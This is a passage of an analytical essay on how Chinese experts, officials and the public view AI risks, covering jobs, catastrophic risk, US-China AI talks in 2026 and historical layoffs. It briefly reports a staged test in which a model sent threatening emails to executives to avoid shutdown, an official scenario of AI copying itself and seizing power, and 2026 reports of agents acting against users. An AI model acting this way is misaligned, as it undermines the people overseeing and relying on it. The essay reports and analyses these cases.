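The study cannot show how often people discuss job loss compared with loss of control over AI, because the researchers selected comments about drivers from an argument about taxis. A suitable test would count how many posts mention each danger in a random sample of all posts about AI over a year. Nobody seems to have published such a count for Weibo, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), the question-and-answer site Zhihu or the video site Bilibili.

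Deleted posts would distort even that count. Suppose users write 1,000 posts about job loss and 1,000 about loss of control, and censors remove 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. A researcher who collects posts a month later finds 800 and 200, and concludes that people care four times as much about jobs. If censors removed more of the posts about jobs, the count would understate their share instead. Collecting posts within minutes of publication would reduce the problem, but it would miss posts that platforms block before they appear and those that users decide not to write.

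Online comments can also overrepresent a vocal minority. People who comment tend to have stronger feelings than people who scroll past, and trending lists then show their views to other users. Moomoo reports that more than 75 million Weibo users took part in the robotaxi discussion, though that figure probably includes people who only read it. Even if a different person wrote each comment in Sun and colleagues' sample, those writers would equal only about 0.03 percent of that number.

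Online evidence is therefore better for showing that a complaint exists than how common it is. The Wuhan posts show that some people were angry about drivers' livelihoods, that the anger spread nationally within days of the accident, and that censors left at least part of it visible. Surveys with direct questions about loss of control, such as the one by Jungherr and colleagues, are a better guide to what people believe about that danger.

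## Catastrophic risk in Chinese expert and official writing

Chinese experts and officials discuss catastrophic risk from AI, despite the lack of protests about it. Some of the country's best-known computer scientists have warned that AI could escape human control, and official documents have called for keeping it under control since at least 2021. Most of this discussion takes place among specialists, officials and diplomats, and it is unclear how much of it ordinary people hear.

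### Scientists who have warned of it

Andrew Yao has given the starkest warning. He is dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

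*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that Yao spoke in 2025 of "existential risks" from large language models. His example was a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to stop them from shutting it down. This closely resembles a test that the American company Anthropic ran with a fictional firm. If Yao meant this test, his example is evidence of what a model may do in a staged conflict, not of something that happened at a real company.

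Two other scientists with links to the government have used similar language. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, joined Yao and many foreign researchers in warning of "an irreversible loss of human control" in a 2024 article in Science. Zeng Yi, whose centres ran two of the surveys on existential risk, told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He also signed that year's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

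Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, has written about the subject for longer. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his views to a 2015 article about a "superbrain", in which he was hopeful but admitted he did not know whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work a person can. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that nobody can control. Logogram finds the paper confused because it recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then calls the same approach extremely difficult a paragraph later.

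Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up work on defences, saying that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He has not said he regrets signing.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which each gain in AI capability should come with an equal gain in safety. The name refers to the 45-degree line that such progress would follow on a graph of capability against safety. He thinks safety now lags well behind. The two quantities have no common unit, so the law works better as a slogan than as a way to measure progress. Logogram judges that his laboratory produces much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

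Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, told an audience in Wuzhen in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about the difficulty of steering neural networks, not warning of catastrophe, and his main worries were bias and deepfake fraud. He dismissed the risk that people would use AI to make weapons. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

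These three people are prominent, but they do not show how common such views are among Chinese AI researchers, because Logogram deliberately chose three of the most outspoken. Chinese experts also rarely contradict the Party in public. Logogram argues that they still have considerable freedom when the leadership has not settled on a position, so the issues they raise give some indication of what they think. A few may simply want to be seen among the world's far-sighted scientists.

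### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. They describe it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, conclude that it mainly represents China in international discussions and also advises the government.

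The Association is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Its most visible champion is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She says the Association has government support, but neither she nor the government has said what that support is.

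| As of June 2025 | China's Association | Britain's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing bodies | New government organisation |
| Staff | No dedicated staff apparent | More than 100 |
| Budget | No separate budget apparent | £50 million a year at its founding |
| Testing of advanced models | Some members do it separately | The institute does it |

After China took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the first two AI safety institutes were announced, Chinese experts began to want one of their own. Several discussed the idea publicly at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up bodies and websites, hoping to be chosen. The government settled on a network, which let it include most of them without choosing one over the others.

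The Association's founding text proposes early-warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans" and calls for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. France and India did not discuss whether advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier.

However, the Association presents itself differently at home and abroad. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Its website was only in English when Singer and colleagues examined it, so a Chinese reader would have been unlikely to come across it.

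### Loss of control and misuse in official documents

Official Chinese texts are easy to misread because one word, *anquan* (安全), means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about an AI system escaping human control, a data leak or a chatbot that criticises the Party. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess the *anquan* of their models, but in practice the assessments mainly cover politically sensitive content.

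Some documents are clearer. In 2021, a science ministry committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI *anquan*, and listed it with public safety problems such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The official explanation of that goal mentioned risks to employment, privacy and international norms. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in People's Daily, calling for research on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

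The most detailed treatment is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. A national standards committee issued it in September 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and published a second version a year later. The two versions treat the main catastrophic risks as follows:

- **Loss of control.** The 2024 version describes a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take power from people. The 2025 version keeps this scenario, adds that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, and makes the prevention of loss of control one of its guiding principles.
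- **Misuse.** The 2024 version covers AI that helps people without expert training to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks. The 2025 version explains more of the mechanism. Models learn basic weapons science from their training data, and tools that let them look up further information could help extremists fill in the rest.

The second version therefore treats catastrophe more seriously, and it also has a passage on employment. But both versions are guidance that companies do not have to follow. Each lists dozens of risks, from biased output to leaked data, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of how urgent officials think it is.

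A stronger sign of attention from senior leaders came in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's body of about two dozen top officials, held only its second study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither text specifies a catastrophe that these measures are meant to prevent.

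### What Trump and Xi agreed

The May 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing produced an agreement to talk about AI, but no published guardrails. Trump said on the flight home that guardrails and sales of Nvidia's H200 chips had been on the agenda. The Next Web judged his remarks to be more a procedural signal than a policy announcement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the meeting covers aircraft, beef and rare earths, but not AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced only that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

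Even that was partly a revival. The United States and China had agreed on an AI dialogue in November 2023 and held a first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the new talks took place in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

During that visit, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese one to an "AI" dialogue. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, although the term usually means AI far more capable than any human. The American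 wording is therefore not evidence that the two governments agreed to discuss machines that might overpower people.

The incident channel could help in an emergency if it works. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But two days before the leaders' next meeting, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

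Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase may overstate their agreement, because on the same day Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

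Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers many more decisions but is vaguer, because an officer could be "involved" by approving a machine's list of targets after a few seconds, with little control over the outcome.

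### Chinese experts who disagree

Many Chinese experts think exaggeration is the greater problem with large models. Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University, told Fu's sources that people generalise from isolated successes and promise too much. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, called the field exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance. In April 2025 Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, said large models were overhyped and still far from real production tools.

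Fu calls this scepticism the prevailing consensus, but his survey evidence dates from March 2023, before Chinese companies released their first chatbots. Sun's judgement is also outdated, since many people in China now use generative AI for office paperwork.

These critics were also mostly arguing about money and research priorities. They feared that provinces would build duplicate facilities, or that large models would crowd out other research. Zhu leads a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence, so he evidently believes very capable AI is possible, but he thinks large models are the wrong way to get there. Someone with that view may find today's warnings premature and still worry about later systems.

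A different objection concerns who benefits from warnings. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong (2025) asks why countries sign declarations at conferences and then go back to competing if AI really threatens everyone's survival. Dong argues that nobody can settle which AI risk is greatest, so governments and companies compete to define it in ways that suit them. In Dong's account, American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes its companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

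Dong's argument extends beyond the United States. Europe's emphasis on ethics, Dong argues, suits its expertise in regulation, and China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong does not claim that existential risk is an American invention, and insists that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks.

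The argument helps explain why different countries emphasise different dangers, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss any of them, because a company can profit from a true warning. American companies' publicity was also not the only way the idea reached China. Huang was writing about machines that might surpass people six years before the founding of Anthropic, one of the firms Dong names. Fu Ying, who leads the centre where Dong's article appeared, has herself urged the major AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks.

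### How much of this reaches the public

Logogram argues that the scientists' warnings are meant for people in China. Most of the warnings it cites are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. For people who follow AI with moderate interest, they are among the most authoritative views. This is a good reply to the suspicion that Chinese experts talk about safety only to impress foreigners, but it does not show that the speeches reached a large audience. People who follow AI closely enough to watch a conference speech are a small part of the public.

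Some of the best-known texts were published in English, which made them hard for most Chinese people to read. Fu Ying announced the Association to newspaper readers in the South China Morning Post, and Dong's article first appeared in China Daily. *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), which China Daily published during Xi's visit to Washington, was also written mainly for foreigners.

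Fiction has probably introduced far more people to the idea of losing control of AI than expert or official writing has. In *The Wandering Earth 2*, one of the biggest Chinese films of 2023, a computer called MOSS secretly causes a series of global disasters. The film earned about 4 billion yuan, or around 80 million admissions at roughly 50 yuan a ticket. A story like this makes loss of control easy to imagine, but it may also lead people to treat it as just entertainment.

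This kind of familiarity could help explain why Chinese respondents in the nine-country survey leaned towards agreeing that uncontrolled AI could threaten human survival. The survey cannot show where they got the idea. They may have heard it from a scientist, seen it in a film, or simply found the statement plausible when Ipsos asked them about it.

News of real incidents is another possible route. In the summer of 2026, stories about AI agents acting against their users' wishes became prominent enough to affect diplomacy, and Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks during Xi's visit, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. But Chinese coverage of the planned talks often focused more on American anxiety than on rogue agents. State media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was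 winning the AI race, Asia Times (2026) reports.

Nobody seems to have measured how many Chinese people followed the incidents. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences could find out by repeating its 2023 question about AI news.

### Concern, diplomacy or both

There are good reasons to think diplomacy shaped the official statements. The Association was set up to deal with foreigners. In the 2024 talks with the United States, Foreign Ministry diplomats responsible for North America led the Chinese side, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the Association mainly to take part in global discussions.

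Some of the safety arguments also suit Chinese industry. In her article on the Association, Fu Ying argued that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, have safety advantages because outsiders can spot their problems. Chinese companies are among the leading developers of such models. Fu was answering the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe.

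Diplomacy explains the domestic documents less well. The Party could get a seat at a conference in Paris without holding a Politburo study session or issuing guidance to Chinese engineers. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed domestic safety commitments modelled on an international set. The leadership also has a selfish reason to worry. China blocks many foreign AI services, so an accident with a Chinese model would probably do more harm at home and be harder to blame on anyone else.

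The two motives can also support each other. In *The Beijing Brief* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, Edelman, who takes part in Brookings' long-running talks with Tsinghua, describes the talks as resting on mutual interest without mutual trust. A government would send people to such talks if it feared AI accidents or if it wanted influence over global rules.

Chinese leaders probably take the danger seriously enough to prepare for an accident, but not yet seriously enough to slow AI development. Monitoring, emergency plans and a hotline require little sacrifice, so they are weaker evidence of concern than mandatory tests for loss of control, with the power to delay a model that failed. Such tests would slow Chinese companies in a race their government wants them to win. China had no binding safety requirements of that kind for advanced models in June 2025, according to Singer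 and colleagues. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both Xi and Trump rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development in September 2026.

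## Explanations from economic history and daily experience

Several writers explain Chinese attitudes to AI by what people have lived through: forty years of fast growth, the mass layoffs of the late 1990s, a job market that has since stalled, and technology that made daily life easier. Each explanation implies that attitudes should differ by age, region and class, so surveys can test it, at least roughly. The explanations account for fear of job loss much better than for why people say so little about catastrophic risk.

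### Four decades of growth

Sheehan uses China's growth to explain why officials were slow to worry about AI and jobs. Senior Party leaders, whose average age is about 60, saw output per person grow 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, while it doubled in the United States. Chinese cities gained 600 million residents between 1985 and 2020. Many people lost jobs along the way, but most ended up much better off. Sheehan guesses that officials expected AI's productivity gains to work out the same way, and that many ordinary people had a similar gut feeling.

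If he is right, worry should rise when growth slows, and it should be strongest among people too young to have built a career during the boom. The timing fits, since his policy specialists became more worried about jobs after several poor years for wage earners. The evidence on age is mixed. One Chinese survey found young people clearly more anxious about work, while another found only a slight difference. Young workers in most countries have less experience and less secure jobs, so some of the age difference would probably exist even without a boom.

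South Korea is evidence against this argument. It also grew rich within a lifetime, yet in the S&P Global poll its people were more worried about their jobs than Chinese people were. One could reply that South Korea's fastest growth ended longer ago and the memory of it has faded. In that case, the memory of growth is a weak defence against anxiety, and China's will fade too.

People have learned that growth eventually makes up for losses. A laid-off weaver, for example, may find a better job. The growth argument could explain calm about catastrophe only if people apply this lesson very broadly, even to extinction, from which no recovery is possible.

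### The xiagang layoffs

People in the northeast, the centre of heavy industry under central planning, learned a different lesson from the same decades. Sheehan concedes in a footnote that older state workers there did badly out of the reforms and that the region still has not really recovered. From 1997 the government kept the state firms it considered strategic and left the rest to restructure, merge or collapse. Workers who were laid off were described as *xiagang*, which literally means stepping down from one's post.

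State firms laid off 28.18 million people between 1998 and 2003, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Employment Situation and Policies* (2004). Most of these layoffs came by the end of 2001, when the total had already passed 25.5 million, according to an earlier government paper reported in O'Neill's *China warns of 20 million urban jobless*. China Labour Bulletin, a labour rights group founded in Hong Kong, estimates that six in ten state-firm workers lost their jobs between 1998 and 2004.

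The official totals of laid-off workers are probably too low. In *Labour Market Reform and the Plight of the Laid-off Proletariat*, a 2002 article based partly on interviews in Wuhan, Solinger explains that the official definition covered only people who had held a formal state job, still had ties to their firm and had found no other work. She cites the economist Hu Angang's estimate that as many as 46 million jobs disappeared in the second half of the 1990s.

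These workers lost more than a wage. The work unit, or *danwei*, also provided housing, medical care, schooling and a pension, and colleagues were neighbours, Zilan Qian writes in her Asterisk essay. Half of the 300,000 industrial workers in Tiexi, a district of the northeastern city of Shenyang, lost their jobs.

From 1998 the government tried to help by requiring state firms that laid people off to set up re-employment centres. These were supposed to pay a living allowance for up to three years, cover insurance contributions, and provide training and job offers. China Daily's *Promoting Re-employment* (2004) explains that a third of the money was generally meant to come from local government, a third from the firm and a third from social insurance funds. But many of the firms were likely to struggle to pay their share. According to a Chinese labour ministry newsletter that Solinger cites,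 67 percent of laid-off workers at the end of 1998 came from firms that were losing money.

The central government added 73.1 billion yuan over six years. That is about 2,600 yuan for each of 28.18 million people, enough to pay Wuhan's standard allowance of 280 yuan a month for nine months.

Official and independent accounts of the results are far apart:

| Who reported it | Finding |
|---|---|
| Labour minister, 2002 | 90 percent of laid-off workers received help from the centres |
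| Labour minister, 2002 | 17 million of 26 million had found work again |
| Hubei province's official union, late 1990s | 36 percent of nearly 2,500 workers sampled were getting the allowance |
| Wuhan union official, 2000 | 19 percent of the city's laid-off, surplus and idle workers had a place in a centre |
| Chinese trade union journal, 1997 | 3.5 percent of laid-off workers were in training |

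The minister's figures come from Xinhua's *17 million former SOE employees get jobs in China* (2002), and the others from Solinger. Part of the gap may be due to coverage improving over time. The Wuhan figure also includes people who were still on a firm's books, and Solinger mostly interviewed people working on the street, who were probably worse off than average. But many of the claimed 17 million new jobs may not have lasted. In Wuhan, 44 percent of the people the textile centre placed in jobs soon lost them for reasons unrelated to their performance.

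*How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?* (Giles, Park and Cai, 2003) provides the best independent evidence, from a survey of five large cities at the end of 2001. It found that public programmes reached few people and that most of those who had left jobs lived on help from others, mainly members of their own household. Older workers and women suffered most. Giles (2008) adds that large shares of laid-off workers spent long periods unemployed or left the labour force. Many Chinese families therefore had good reason to think they could not count on the state when an industry collapsed.

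### The "last bus"

Qian borrows the idea of the "last bus" from research on emigration. For *The would-be migrant*, the anthropologist Biao Xiang did fieldwork between 2004 and 2007 in Liaoning, a northeastern province, among people waiting to take low-skilled jobs abroad. They paid an average of about $8,000 for a two- or three-year contract in Japan, Singapore or South Korea. Sun Dianjun, 27, sold his house and his wife's food stall to get to Singapore, where he found that his monthly wage of $550 would never cover the cost.

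Xiang argues that such people were in a hurry because China was developing so fast. They had seen well-connected people get rich overnight from the sale of state firms, and they feared that the chance to catch up was disappearing: "Every passing bus was the last bus." Neighbours praised migrants who succeeded and mocked people cheated by dishonest agents, reasoning that others had managed to go.

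Qian extends the idea from Liaoning in the 2000s to the whole country. On her account, learning English was the last bus around the turn of the century, coding was the last bus in the late 2010s, and AI is the last bus now. Her argument relies on four beliefs:

1. The change is coming whatever anyone does.
2. The chance to benefit from it will be brief.
3. The state will not rescue those who miss it.
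4. People who fail have only themselves to blame.

The more AI frightens people who hold these beliefs, the faster they will adopt it. Qian's argument therefore predicts high acceptance and high fear in the same person. The Tencent and Fudan University study fits this prediction, since it found that skilled AI users were more anxious than beginners. The rush to install OpenClaw also fits, at least among those who feared for their careers.

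The belief that opportunities are brief also has independent support. In *Reform Windfall as Redistribution*, Belguise, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Chinese adults. Half of them first read three stories about people who got rich in the reform era with little skill or effort, for example through compensation for a demolished house. Among the other half, "opportunities of the era" scored highest of four explanations for the wealth of the rich, above connections, ability and effort, and luck.

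Reading the stories lowered support for redistribution by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and by more among people under economic pressure. Belguise and colleagues suggest that people see such windfalls as a substitute for government help. This could partly explain why anxious workers look for the next opportunity instead of demanding protection, though the effect is small and the survey was not about AI.

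Fewer Chinese people now seem to believe that those who fall behind have only themselves to blame. *Is It Me or the Economic System?*, by Mazzocco and Kennedy, presents national surveys from 2004, 2009, 2014 and 2023. In the first three, respondents mainly blamed poverty on lack of ability, lack of effort and poor education, much as Qian describes. By 2023 unequal opportunity had become the most popular explanation, and only 33 percent thought lack of effort was important. People may still rush to learn AI even if they consider the system unfair.

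History alone cannot explain why people accept AI but fear losing their jobs to it. India had no xiagang, but people there also tend to be positive about AI and worried about their jobs. A competitive job market and a weak safety net may be enough to produce both attitudes.

Age also complicates this explanation, because workers who lost their jobs in their forties and fifties are now roughly 70 or older, while the young report more anxiety about work. Young people would have had to learn about the layoffs from their families or from public culture. But Qian herself writes that censors removed much of the record of xiagang and that television dramas celebrate the people who did well. Young graduates could also have formed the same attitude from their own search for work, without knowing much about the 1990s.

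The most useful test would compare regions. If growth taught people to relax, people in Shenyang should be more afraid of AI than people in Shenzhen, and slower to accept it. If Qian is right, people in Shenyang should be more afraid but at least as quick to accept it, unless the mentality has spread so evenly that region no longer matters. No published survey on AI seems to make this comparison. Wu and Sun's study of factory workers covers only Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, and the labour shortage there explains the workers' calm at least as well as the growth argument.

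The kinds of jobs people hold in each country give Qian's argument some support. White-collar workers make up only a fifth of the workforce in China and half in the United States, according to The Irish Times' *As AI anxiety jolts Wall Street, China wonders what all the fuss*, and many of those in China have protected state jobs. Yet the S&P Global poll found Chinese people and Americans almost equally worried. Chinese people should be much less worried if fear depends only on how exposed their jobs are to AI. Memories of xiagang might explain the similar results, but so might the survey's sample of internet users, which probably included too many people with desk jobs.

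The last-bus argument is less useful for explaining attitudes to catastrophe. It describes a danger that one person can escape by moving faster than others, but nobody can escape a loss of human control by taking a course. People who think technological change is unstoppable may see no point in discussing where it leads. Fei Zhaojun, the laid-off programmer who thought people had to use AI even if it ended in disaster, seemed to reason this way. Such reasoning would explain why some people are resigned to catastrophe, but not why others don't believe it will happen.

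Not everyone was resigned to xiagang. Solinger mentions reports that workers and pensioners were protesting in the streets increasingly often at the time. Xiang's *You've Got to Rely on Yourself . . . and the State!* describes both frustration and hope among laid-off workers, landless farmers and migrants. Some people also learned from Chinese history that a visible loss is worth complaining about, which is consistent with the taxi drivers' complaints in Wuhan.

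### Whether worry about jobs crowds out worry about catastrophe

A simpler explanation is that people who are worried about rent and work have little concern left for remote dangers. This is an example of what psychologists call the finite pool of worry, the idea that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

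No study seems to have tested the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis on worries about AI with a Chinese sample. In the closest study, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the arrival of Covid-19 to study worry about other threats, including climate change, in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and also found little sign of reduced climate concern.

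Other studies point the other way. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed. It cites earlier observations that pressing daily concerns may dilute climate anxiety, especially among people facing serious hardship. An unemployed Chinese graduate's situation is closer to that kind of hardship than to a pandemic that affected everyone at once.

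The main experiments on AI tested the opposite effect, whether talk of catastrophic risk distracts people from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each participant saw five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or none.

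Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point in the two experiments that used a 5-point scale. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. They may have made these harms seem less serious in one experiment, by 0.42 points on a 10-point scale, but the effect did not appear in a larger repeat.

These results concern critics' fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The Chinese case requires evidence of the reverse effect, that worry about jobs distracts people from the risk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi also showed some participants headlines about immediate harms, and their published data on this group could help to test for that effect, but they report only the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

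American participants in their experiments also ranked catastrophe behind nearer problems. They thought AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe than immediate harms, although they expected the two to be about equally serious if they happened.

Effects on individuals may also differ from effects on public debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund and regulate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk. The paper is a philosophical analysis, not a measure of public opinion, but this finding counts against the assumption that one concern must grow at the other's expense.

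Comparisons between countries also count against the idea that fear of job loss crowds out worry about catastrophic risk. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Americans and Taiwanese agreed more than mainland Chinese respondents with the statements about both mass unemployment and human survival. If crowding out were at work, the countries more worried about jobs should be less worried about survival.

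A version of the argument about attention holds up better. Sisco and colleagues' results suggest that people can stop thinking about a danger yet be just as worried when reminded of it. That would fit a public that tends to agree AI could threaten humanity when Ipsos asks, but rarely mentions it otherwise. It would not explain why Americans, who also have near-term worries, have built a public campaign.

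Researchers could test both versions by showing some Chinese respondents news about AI layoffs, then asking how much they worry about loss of control and which AI topics they would discuss with a friend.

### Falling expectations and the crisis of meaning

Some Chinese commentators think that AI anxiety is mostly not about AI. Wang Hanyang, a technology writer, told ChinaTalk that for about fifty years each generation could expect to live better than its parents. Now that this is less certain, he says, many people face what he calls a crisis of meaning, with no hobbies or personal values to fall back on.

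Yang Rui, a psychologist at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, blames the schools. In a WeChat essay viewed more than 100,000 times, she argues that children learn to ask whether something will be on the test but never what they care about. If results are all that matters, she writes, AI is "simply a more advanced tool" than a person. Chinese families also pay heavily for those results, spending 17.1 percent of household income on education, the highest share in the world.

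Expectations have clearly fallen. In 2004, 62 percent of respondents agreed that "in our country, effort is always rewarded", but in 2023 only 28 percent did, according to Mazzocco and Kennedy. In every income bracket, more people than before said their family's situation had got worse. Part of the drop may come from the switch from face-to-face surveys to online ones in 2023, since people may be franker online. The 2023 surveys also came soon after China's harsh Covid lockdowns. But a fall of 34 points is probably too large for these factors to explain fully. *Getting Ahead in Today's China*, the academic study of the same surveys, calls it a significant shift in attitudes.

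Most of this pessimism arrived before AI had changed much office work, so AI is unlikely to have caused it. In January 2026, state media remade "New Boy", a 1999 pop song about the bright future of computers, as "New Bot". Qian reports that the remake was not a hit, and that people returned to the original and left comments mourning the optimism of that time.

If expectations are the cause, anxiety should be highest among young people who studied hard for desk jobs, and survey results broadly fit this. But the pattern would be the same if people simply feared losing income. State employees could help separate the two explanations. Their desk jobs are secure, so they should have little fear of dismissal, but if expectations are the cause, they should still feel a crisis of meaning. Nobody seems to have surveyed them on this.

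The crisis of meaning is also hard to reconcile with the metaphor of the last bus. *China's Vibe Shift* (Gao, 2026) describes young people who have chosen not to catch the bus. They reject the usual markers of success and move to smaller cities or take blue-collar or rural work. Qian replies that even people who say they are "lying flat", or refusing to compete, do not really give up, because the pressure on them is too strong. Each description is probably true of some people.

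It is even less clear how a crisis of meaning would affect concern about catastrophe. People who have stopped believing in the future might not care whether AI threatens it, or they might find predictions of disaster especially convincing. Because a crisis of meaning could either lower or raise concern, it does little to explain why the Chinese public rarely discusses catastrophic risk.

### Useful technology and pride in DeepSeek

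New technology has also brought Chinese people large benefits. Qian writes that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025, while the whole European Union had 8,500 in 2023. Shoppers went straight from cash to paying by phone, including people who had never had a bank card. Wang spoke to ChinaTalk from a town in rural Yunnan that had got its first modern highway only a few years earlier. He thinks the benefits have been so obvious that people are slow to ask about the downsides.

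This experience should make people in poorer regions enthusiastic too, since railways and broadband reached them late but spread quickly. It should also make people expect AI to be useful without making them feel secure in their jobs, which is what the international polls found in China. However, people did not adopt earlier technologies entirely by choice. Qian points out that they pay by phone partly because most shops make it hard to pay any other way.

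National pride adds to the optimism about AI. Bob Chen, the venture investor, told ChinaTalk that Chinese people see AI as a source of pride, and that DeepSeek's success in 2025 set the tone because it showed that China had "made it". He also credits effective propaganda. Chinese optimism was already high in 2022, so pride in DeepSeek did not create it. That pride may have raised Ipsos' 2025 figures, because the polling took place only a few months after DeepSeek became famous. People who are proud of DeepSeek may still fear what its products will do to their own jobs.

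Of the explanations from experience, good experiences with technology best explain why Chinese respondents were less inclined than Americans to see AI as a threat to survival. People who have mostly seen technology solve problems may expect it to solve the next one, which fits the Chinese answers about existential threats in the nine-country survey. Taiwan is again a reason for caution, because its people have also had decades of useful technology and have a world-leading chip industry to be proud of. They were about as hopeful as mainlanders that AI would help with existential threats, but more worried that AI could itself be an existential threat.

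## Explanations from censorship, official messages and distrust of Western warnings

Taiwan differs from the mainland most obviously in its politics. On the mainland, censors delete unwelcome posts, the government promotes AI as a national project, and officials dismiss American warnings about it as fearmongering. Any of these could keep people from worrying about catastrophic risk, or from talking about it.

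### Whether the quiet reflects control

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang attributes the lack of public resistance to "control, not consent". She cites the KPMG survey, in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents but only 35 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. She argues against taking the Chinese figure at face value because the government censors views that conflict with its aims and has dismantled the organisations that could turn private concern into public pressure.

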